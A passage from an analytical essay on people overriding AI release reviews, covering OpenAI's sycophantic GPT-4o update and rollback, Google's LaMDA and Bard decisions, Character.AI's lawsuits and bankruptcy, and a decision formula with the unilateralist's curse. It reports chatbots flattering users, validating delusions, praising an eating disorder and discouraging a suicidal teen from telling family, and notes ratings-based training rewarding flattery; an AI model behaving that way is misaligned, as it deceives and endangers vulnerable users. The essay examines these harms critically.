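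The supporters of HH had figures showing that users liked it, while its critics had an impression, and no rule set how much that impression should count. Whoever decided to release HH did not have to hide anything or pressure a tester. In a review like this, the champion of a popular metric can win just by pointing to the results, even if everyone follows the procedure.

The A/B tests were also poor evidence that HH was safe. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train the model, and the A/B test results included the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would therefore tend to score well because of its flattery. Epic's test of its sepsis model had a similar weakness, because it gave the model credit for detecting what doctors already suspected.

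An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people, too few to affect the overall ratings much. Some of them might rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with their delusions.

Still, the decision was harder than it looks now. Expert testers can dislike a change that is harmless or that users find helpful. If any tester's discomfort could stop a launch, releases would depend heavily on personal taste, and users would wait longer for improvements in coding or science.

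OpenAI could have delayed HH to check the testers' impression. It could have given both HH and the existing model a few hundred bad plans and false beliefs, counted how often each agreed, and weighed the result against its other numbers. Staff were already working on sycophancy tests, so the delay might have been short.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

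By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's message, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

The quick reversal shows the value of being able to undo a release. But users who believed the praise had no reason to report it, so a company that relies on complaints may take much longer to discover a subtler version of the same problem.

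The rollback also left some of the flattery in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its responses as "more balanced". But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

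### Harm to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases show that ChatGPT sometimes encouraged dangerous beliefs, but they don't show how many of the crises would have happened without it. They also cover a much longer period than the five days in April.

One of the people who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that on the day they filed, OpenAI published a post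 about improving its safeguards and said its top priority was to avoid making "a hard moment worse". OpenAI also acknowledged that its protections could "degrade" in long conversations. Raine's conversations about suicide began before the April update, so the update could not have started them.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut on August 5, 2025, more than three months after the rollback. According to the Daily Journal, the complaints allege that for months GPT-4o had reinforced his belief that family and friends were trying to kill him. If that is right, the flattery was a lasting problem with GPT-4o, not only with HH.

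Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Four of the users in those cases had died by suicide. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the cases, the complaint over the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey alleges that OpenAI and Altman bypassed meaningful safety testing.

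The connection between the deaths and the hurried launch of May 2024 is uncertain. The week of testing that employees complained about was for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so doubling it would probably not have revealed how the model would affect a distressed teenager over hundreds of messages. OpenAI had also changed the model several times by the spring of 2025.

The plaintiffs would do better to argue that OpenAI should have tested for emotional harm at all. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at the company, asked an earlier model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

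Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Troubled or lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the pattern alone does not show that heavy use harmed them.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These early steps do not decide whether GPT-4o caused any of the deaths.

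Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. They allege that it promised safety while moving from one release to the next without enough testing, and that it used sycophancy to keep people engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

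### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

OpenAI's most important promise in May 2025 was to let behavior problems block a launch. It said it would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality before each release, and would stop a launch because of testers' impressions or other indirect evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers' concerns about HH could have been enough to stop its release.

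The company also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations
- change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy
- give users more control over ChatGPT's personality

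There is good evidence that the product improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Users can also now choose from several personalities.

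It is less clear whether testers can now stop a popular model. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI could still block a bad update while pursuing that goal, but the goal recreates the pressure that helped get HH released despite testers' doubts.

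Neither the 2026 lawsuits, which allege that OpenAI still tests too little, nor the protections for teenagers it introduced in August 2026 establish whether it kept this promise. A company can add safeguards without giving its testers more power. A launch that OpenAI delayed because testers objected, despite good user ratings, would be better evidence. Outsiders might never hear of such a delay, since a company has little reason to announce that it nearly released a flawed model.

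## Google's chatbots: the gate holds, the champions leave, the gate loosens

The public learned in 2023 that Google had spent years quietly refusing to release a powerful chatbot called LaMDA, and that the chatbot's two main champions, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had quit in frustration in 2021. They founded Character.AI, whose users could talk to chatbots playing almost any character. After OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, Google rushed out a chatbot called Bard, although two of the company's reviewers had reportedly advised against it.

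Character.AI attracted millions of users, faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Google's refusal therefore led closely related technology to develop separately inside and outside the company.

### Why Google would not release LaMDA

The fullest account of the dispute is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. It relies largely on people familiar with the events, and both champions declined interview requests.

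De Freitas, then an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project and wanted it to imitate human conversation better than any earlier program. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 paper, under the name Meena, and reported that it had learned from 40 billion words of social media conversations. Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications).

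The two men asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. OpenAI had recently given researchers access to its own model, GPT-2, before releasing it to the public. Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020.

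Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after its employees protested Project Maven. One was that AI tools should be "built and tested for safety". A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. It is unclear which tests the chatbot failed or how badly.

Current and former employees said executives were cautious because they feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising business, as well as for safety. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in annual revenue. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version in May 2022 and decided against it when his conclusions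 caused controversy. Google fired Lemoine, saying his concerns lacked merit and he had broken its confidentiality rules.

In 2020 Google also blocked its AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from publishing a paper on the dangers of models like LaMDA. Gebru said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Google could still have had sound safety reasons for withholding its chatbots, but blocking the paper makes it harder to tell how much the gate protected users rather than Google.

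Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay and keep working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021. "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer later explained. Google told the Journal that their work had been interesting, but a research prototype is very different from a reliable product that people can safely use every day.

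### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its directors. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, reports that Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red" by December.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff in a recording heard by The New York Times. She said Walker told the council that this was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." According to the Times report, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose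 speed over caution*, Walker wanted AI projects fast-tracked, but some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai then told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness (reducing bias). She was openly proposing to weaken one part of the gate while leaving its most important part unchanged. Whether that was reasonable depends on what the missing 15 or 20 percent consisted of, which Bloomberg didn't report.

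The gate was weaker than Google's refusals had made it look. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google's cloud business. Research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children needed a review by Gennai's team, but many other projects did not. Google had kept LaMDA internal largely because executives wanted to, so when they changed their minds, few rules prevented its release.

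Microsoft was under the same pressure. Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote to colleagues in March 2023 that worrying at that moment about things they could fix later was an "absolutely fatal error". Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, told the Times that the company's commitment to responsible AI "remains steadfast".

### The risk assessment for Bard

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and within days it made a factual error in its own promotional demonstration. An employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company was "trying to respond super quickly". When Google asked staff to test Bard, one called it "a pathological liar". Others reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its advice on scuba diving could kill. One employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message that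 nearly 7,000 people viewed.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

Gennai disputes this account. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She also said reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger protections and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as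 a limited experiment because of the internal debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority.

The two accounts agree that Gennai changed the document and that the revised version no longer advised against launch. They disagree mainly about how she treated the severity of the risks. Both could be partly right, since she may have added risks to the list and also rated some of them as less serious. Comparing the original evaluation with the version that reached the senior leaders would settle the matter, but neither is public.

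A company can reasonably divide the work as Gennai did, with reviewers describing the dangers and someone else deciding, because reviewers know the risks best but executives also have to weigh a product's benefits. But the executives then need to know how serious the reviewers think the dangers are. If they knew that two reviewers considered Bard unready and launched it anyway, their decision was something like a risk acceptance. If they did not know, the gate's approval was not real, and the launch was an override even though the right people had signed off.

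Google called Bard an "experiment", and employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders believed the public might forgive the faults of a product with that label. Lynda Chin had called MD Anderson's Watson project an experiment too, but doctors were not supposed to treat patients with it, while members of the public could ask Bard anything. The label did not make Bard's answers safer, although Google did limit who could use it at first, which reduced the number of people it could mislead. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the head of Bard also assured employees that the chatbot was "not search". Officials at Veterans Affairs, by contrast, later compared their chatbots to search engines.

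Bard may also have been safer than its critics feared. Some Google staff thought the company had checked it enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. A journalist who tried Bard for Fortune (2023) found it "deliberately tame" most of the time, though it wrote a gushing love sonnet. Neither Bloomberg nor the Times reported an injury caused by Bard's advice, but both articles appeared within weeks of the launch, too soon to show much about its safety.

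### Character.AI without Google's reviewers

Character.AI released its software in 2022. Users could create chatbots or talk to other people's, including imitations of Socrates and stock characters such as psychologists. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that its founders promised "personalized superintelligence".

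In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license some of Character.AI's technology and rehire both founders. About 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees went with them to work on Google's Gemini models. Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that the company's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round.

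Weeks later, in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of long and deeply intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. More families then sued. In one case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. Plaintiffs filed three further complaints in September 2025. In one, the plaintiffs alleged that the product's makers had designed it to abuse children and then "walked away a billion dollars richer", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

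Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, about three years after it released them. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling the change one of several "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' policies. In 2026, Character.AI began monitoring conversations more closely and offering more help to users who mention suicide. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI settled with families in several states in January 2026. The settlements did not resolve whether the chatbots had caused the deaths, or whether Google shared responsibility for them, as the families' lawyers argued.

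### Bankruptcy and an auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The company's costs mattered at least as much as the safety of its product. It spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, about $7 million a month, while its revenue in August was $5.3 million. By then it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Landymore, *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*, 2026). Advertising, tighter usage limits and cheaper models had not closed the gap. In its court filings, the company described large legal costs as a contributing factor but acknowledged that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

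The sale raised a new safety question, about users' private conversations. The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer to open the auction. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to disclose that the backer was an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale, saying the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'.

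On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' accounts and chats will move with the platform, which the company says is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

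The buyer, a firm formed within the past month, has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards. If the sale closes, it will decide how those standards apply to a product that Google's executives had thought too risky to release in its early form.

### Were the champions or the reviewers right?

Google lost a lead by holding LaMDA back. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs AI at Microsoft, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and believes an earlier release could have changed the course of the industry (ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*). By July 2023 Google had also lost everyone who wrote its 2017 paper on the transformer, several of whom left to found startups, according to Advisor Perspectives (2023). Nemade, who had seen the early refusals, thought the "code red" had brought some positive changes.

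This supports Shazeer and De Freitas's judgment of the technology's appeal, but it is weaker evidence that Google should have released LaMDA in 2021. Nobody knows whether the public would have liked it as much as ChatGPT, and an invented fact or an abusive reply from Google might have done more damage than one from a little-known startup. A decision can also be good for a product's potential users even if the company loses its lead. Google later built Gemini, so the delay did not shut it out of the market.

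The allegations against Character.AI support the reviewers. By the time Google was preparing Bard, the chatbot dangers listed by Gennai's team included harm to users who became emotionally attached, which is close to what Garcia says happened to her son. But it is unclear whether anyone at Google raised this danger when executives turned down Meena and LaMDA. The reported objections were about safety and fairness in general, so the reviewers may have been right to worry without foreseeing this particular harm.

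The comparison is also far from controlled. Google had wanted an assistant and a source of information, while Character.AI sold companionship and role-play, and many of its users were teenagers. Google insisted on a perfect child safety score even during its "code red", so a LaMDA released in 2021 might have resembled the tame Bard more than a chatbot that plays a teenager's romantic partner. The founders had also built new models for their startup, and the company changed models again after 2024. Character.AI's history is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if Google had given LaMDA to a few hundred outside researchers, one of its champions' requests. That trial could have given the reviewers evidence at low risk, and it might have persuaded the two men to stay.

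### Leaving as a way past the gate

Shazeer and De Freitas obeyed Google's gate while they worked there, and it no longer applied to them once they left, so they did not override it. Even so, a similar chatbot reached the public without Google's approval within about a year of their departure.

Few of the other champions in these cases could have done the same. Drew Cukor would not have had military drones or access to a war zone at a startup, and a doctor who founds a company still needs hospitals' permission to use its software in patient care. Shazeer and De Freitas needed only their own expertise, investors and computers. Google had published the transformer's design years earlier, and no law required a company to get outside approval before releasing a chatbot.

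Google's refusal still gave some protection, because more than 500 million people used Google Assistant every month, far more than a new startup could reach at first. But it also moved the work to Character.AI, where Shazeer was the chief executive and no longer had to persuade Google executives who could say no. Google's reviewers also lost any chance to insist on an age limit or a ban on romantic role-play.

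The 2024 deal made leaving look even better. Google had refused to let the two men release a chatbot, then paid $2.7 billion for their return and a license to what they had built without its permission. The next engineer whose project fails a review at a large AI company will know how much Google paid. But Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*.

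Google's gate would have come under outside pressure even if its champions had stayed. The champions who left did not build ChatGPT, but its release led Google's leaders to accept risks they had rejected for years. A company's gate can control only that company's releases, and the company has more to lose by keeping the gate closed each time a competitor releases a product. Courts and state attorneys general have authority over every company in the market, but they did not reach Character.AI until millions of people had used its chatbots.

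## When an override corrects a bad gate and when it is dangerous

None of the eight cases contains an override that clearly corrected a bad gate. They differ a good deal in who would have been harmed by a mistake and whether anyone could have undone it.

| Case | Who pushed | Gate | Route | Known beforehand | Who bore the risk | Could use be undone? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
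| Maven in Somalia, 2017 | Drew Cukor, backed by Robert Work | Security and process checks | Use before full checks | The software had had little testing | US operators, Somalis under the drones | Software yes, a strike no | Operators disconnected it; it later spread across US forces |
| Pentagon barrier removal, 2025–26 | Pete Hegseth | Operational testing, security approval | Weakening the gate, waivers | Approvals were slow; an Army prototype had serious security flaws | Troops | Policy yes, a battlefield loss no | Fewer testers; no public failure traced to the cuts |
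| Watson at MD Anderson, 2012–16 | Lynda Chin | IT governance, procurement | Reclassification as research | The technology was unproven | Mainly the hospital and its donors | Project yes, spending no | On hold after $62 million, never in clinical use |
| Veterans Affairs chatbots, 2025 | Two small AI teams | Safeguards for high-impact AI | Comparison with search engines | The teams' own offices had warned of unknown risks | Veterans | Access yes, old notes hardly | No known harm, little means of detecting it |
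| Epic's sepsis model, from about 2018 | Epic's incentives; few known champions | Local validation | Use before validation | Epic's own results; from 2021, Michigan's | Patients | Alerts yes, late treatment no | Missed cases, false alarms, a better second version |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Unnamed people at Microsoft | Deployment Safety Board | Use before approval | The board had not approved it | Bing users in India | Test yes | Little known harm, no known penalty |
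| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | OpenAI's leaders; supporters of the user ratings | Safety tests, launch review | Rushed tests, discounted doubts | Some testers thought the 2025 update felt off | ChatGPT users | Model yes, harm to users no | Rollback within days; lawsuits over deaths |
| Google's chatbots, 2020–23 | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, later Google's executives | Google's own reviews | Departure; later a disputed edit to a risk evaluation | Two reviewers reportedly advised against Bard | Users of Bard and Character.AI | Products yes, a death no | Bard launched; Character.AI faced lawsuits and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 |

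An override that works seldom leads to an audit or a lawsuit, so corrective overrides probably leave fewer public records than dangerous ones. The lack of a clear example among these eight is weak evidence that corrective overrides are rare.

### What a champion gains and risks by skipping a gate

A champion who skips a gate gains whatever the system would have achieved during the delay. Against this stands the harm that the gate would have prevented. On average, skipping the gate pays only if

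b × t > p × c × h

Here b is the system's average benefit per month and t is the number of months the gate would take. The system has a serious defect with probability p, and reviewers would catch such a defect before release with probability c. The harm the defect would do before someone stopped it is h.

Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to schedule appointments. The numbers here are invented. The system would save an average of $50,000 a month, and the review takes six months. There is a 20 percent chance of a serious defect, and reviewers would catch three-quarters of such defects. A faulty scheduler would cost $200,000 a month in missed appointments, but clerks would notice within a month and go back to the old system.

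gain from skipping the review: 6 × $50,000 = $300,000
expected harm: 0.20 × 0.75 × $200,000 = $30,000

Skipping the review is clearly the better choice. Suppose a second system has the same savings, delay and odds, but its defect would expose patients' records on the internet. Nobody could get the records back, and the harm would come to $5 million.

expected harm: 0.20 × 0.75 × $5,000,000 = $750,000

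This time the hospital loses $450,000 on average by skipping the review. Skipping it would pay only if the review took more than 15 months.

Being able to switch a system off helps little if nobody notices that it is failing. The scheduler is safe to release early only because the clerks notice the fault quickly. If they took a year to notice, the harm would reach $2.4 million and the expected harm $360,000, which is more than the gain.

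The result also depends heavily on p. A champion who believed the second system had a 5 percent chance of a serious defect would put the expected harm at $187,500 and skip the review in good conscience. The formula also doesn't account for who receives the gains and who bears the losses. The hospital might keep the $300,000 while its patients suffer most of the harm from the leak. Some harms, such as a death, are hard to weigh against a monthly saving.

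A good outcome does not prove the decision was good. The second system has no serious defect four times out of five, so a champion who skips its review can usually point to a success, even though skipping it loses money on average. The same caution applies to the India test of GPT-4, which seems to have done little damage, and to Maven's detection of a person hiding in the bushes.

Bad outcomes can also mislead us about whether a decision was sound. A hospital may reasonably fund research that fails, so the stronger criticism of MD Anderson is that it paid invoices without confirming that contractors had done the work. It is fairer to judge these decisions by what the person knew at the time or could easily have found out. By that standard, OpenAI handled its 2025 update badly, because a short check for flattery could have settled the testers' doubts.

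### Five conditions for a defensible override

The comparison suggests when an override might be defensible. One condition is that the gate does not check for a real hazard, or that reviewers would never find the defect. In that case c is close to zero and the delay prevents no harm, however dangerous the system is. A security review that repeats an earlier one comes close to this, as did the rule that made soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves. Replacing that rule may be the best example of a correction in any of the cases, though Army commanders pressed for the change openly and did not need an override.

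A slow or clumsy gate may still guard against a real hazard. Chin may have been right that IT governance was a poor fit for her project, but the Watson system still handled patients' records. Hospitals that skipped local validation missed the kind of test Michigan's researchers used to find that the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases. A champion who thinks a gate is useless should be able to name the hazard it was meant to catch and say who else is checking for it.

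Openness improves the estimates used in the formula, though it is not part of the formula itself. If colleagues know that a system is running without approval, they can speak up if they think the champion underestimates the danger, and users can watch for faults. The safety board reportedly learned of Microsoft's test in India only from accounts of strange behavior.

Openness about a policy is not enough, because Hegseth's board can waive checks without publishing the waivers. A soldier can know the policy and still not know whether checks were waived for the tablet they are holding.

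People notice some failures much sooner than others, even when the tools are similar. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was so absurd that users were mocking it within days. When a chatbot leaves a symptom out of a veteran's medical record, there is nothing absurd to notice, and Veterans Affairs could not identify which notes its staff had written with AI. A modest fault can do more damage than a glaring one if it lasts for years instead of a week.

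Whether an override is reversible depends more on whether its harm can be undone than on whether the software can be switched off. Somebody could have switched off or withdrawn the system in all eight cases, but that would not have revived a person killed in a strike or retrieved classified data from an intruder. Over time, an organization can also lose the ability to return to its old system, as the Army corps largely did when it gave up its older network for the new prototype.

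The remaining condition is that the people exposed to the risk had some say. Operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's software when they found it useless, whereas the Somalis under the drones did not know that it existed. Giving people a say is partly a matter of fairness, since someone else usually benefits from a shorter delay. It also brings in information, as when the operators' refusal showed that the software wasn't helping them. But a choice can mean little if the person making it does not understand the danger, as with the teenagers who chose to talk to Character.AI's chatbots.

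Of these conditions, quick detection and full openness matter little if the harm is permanent and falls on people who never agreed to risk it. That makes Maven's first deployment one of the most dangerous of the overrides, even though its operators noticed the faults almost at once and nobody has reported a death from them.

Several of these cases are not clear examples of an override. OpenAI's testers reviewed GPT-4o, but no clear rule required their doubts to stop a launch. Many hospitals never required local validation of the sepsis model, so their staff had nothing to override. Shazeer and De Freitas complied with Google's gate until they left. Hegseth was entitled to cut the testing office's staff, so the objection is that the cuts were unwise, not that he evaded a check.

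Google's launch of Bard meets more of the conditions than most overrides do. The public knew that Google considered the chatbot an experiment and could choose whether to use it. People soon noticed some of its errors, and Google could have withdrawn it. But it is unclear whether the executives who approved the launch knew that the two reviewers had reportedly advised against it. Jen Gennai, who edited their evaluation, says reviewers were not supposed to give such advice.

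### The unilateralist's curse

All of this depends on an estimate of the danger, and champions tend to have the lowest estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that letting the people with the lowest estimates decide causes problems even if everyone is unbiased and wants only the common good.

In their model, each of several people can launch a project alone. The project has a true value that nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the launch is truly bad by one standard deviation of judgment error. Someone will wrongly favor it only if their error is more than one standard deviation on the optimistic side, which happens 16 percent of the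 time. With five people judging independently, the launch stays blocked only if all five avoid that mistake:

chance that all five are right: 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.42
chance that at least one wrongly favors the launch: 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

Each person in the group of five is no less careful than the single judge, but the decision now rests with whoever is most optimistic. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. If the five decided by majority vote instead, they would wrongly approve the launch only about 3 percent of the time.

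A person who knows about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it by being harder to convince. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Both thresholds assume that the true values of possible projects are spread around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates, and that everyone follows the same rule.

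The curse helps explain why official shopping is risky. The Air Force has more than two dozen authorizing officials. Suppose a program manager could ask 24 of them about a system that was bad by one standard deviation. Each would have a 16 percent chance of approving it, and if they judged independently, the chance that at least one would approve it is 98 percent. Real officials share rules and evidence, so their errors overlap and the true figure would be lower, but it would fall to 16 percent only if they all made exactly the same mistakes. A champion who can choose the reviewer therefore still has a better chance of getting a bad system approved than one who can't.

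Competing companies are in the same position. Google could withhold LaMDA, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. The companies also wanted customers, whereas the people in the model want only the common good, so the pressure to launch was presumably stronger than in the model.

### When one person's veto is the problem

Requiring every reviewer to approve a system can also block good ones. Suppose a system is worth deploying by a margin of one standard deviation of the reviewers' errors, and five independent reviewers must all approve it. At least one of them will wrongly refuse it 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the rest support.

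A hospital tool that needs separate approval from the IT, purchasing, legal, security and clinical staff may face a process that rejects too many good systems. This problem is probably the best mathematical argument for champions, who can compensate for it by getting mistaken refusals overturned.

However, the argument works only if the five reviewers are all judging the same thing. If each reviewer is assessing whether the tool is a good idea overall, one pessimist should not outweigh four supporters. But if the security reviewer has found that strangers can read the patient records, four favorable opinions on price and usefulness do not make the records safer. A single veto makes more sense for a serious hazard that only one reviewer can see than for a general dislike of the project.

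A mistaken veto is usually easier to undo than a mistaken launch, because the champion can fix the system or bring more evidence and apply again. That is little help if people are dying for lack of the system in the meantime, as some of Maven's supporters believed they were.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations should defer more to the group, but admit that history gives this advice mixed support. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this admission to argue that acting alone has mostly turned out well. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been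 so deferential to authority that a bias toward acting alone brought them closer to the right balance.

If they are right, a champion's value depends on whether the organization already favors speed or caution. In 2017 the armed services resisted Maven. By 2026 the Pentagon had a board to remove barriers, so one more person pushing for speed was less likely to correct anything.

### Do champions pick good projects?

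Researchers have studied champions for decades, mostly in ordinary product development, and the early results were favorable. Project SAPPHO, published in 1974, compared 43 pairs of innovations and found that those with a champion tended to do better commercially, according to Rutten and colleagues. A study of 45 NASA innovations that same year found that projects with a champion were more likely to receive marketing money once they had passed technical tests.

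But a project with a champion may succeed because the champion chose well or because the champion got it more money. *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior* (Markham, 2000) reports evidence against the first explanation from 213 innovation projects in steel, farm chemicals, industrial chemicals and packaged foods. Champions found resources for their projects and protected them from cancellation, but they were as likely to support projects that performed badly as ones that performed well.

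Opponents, whom Markham calls antagonists, seemed to appear in response to champions. They had no apparent effect on a project's resources or on whether the company ended it. This matches what happened to the critics on Cukor's own team and to the OpenAI staff who thought the 2025 update felt off. These two cases make it plausible that objectors without formal power rarely stop an AI system either, but they cannot confirm the pattern.

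Studies differ on whether champions make a difference. A study of 32 construction projects in Singapore found no significant link between a project manager's championing and how innovative the project was. Rutten and colleagues interviewed people involved in two Dutch building innovations and concluded that firms invest because a champion expresses enthusiasm and confidence. If that is also true of AI, executives may be responding to how sure the champion sounds, and the research gives them little reason to trust that.

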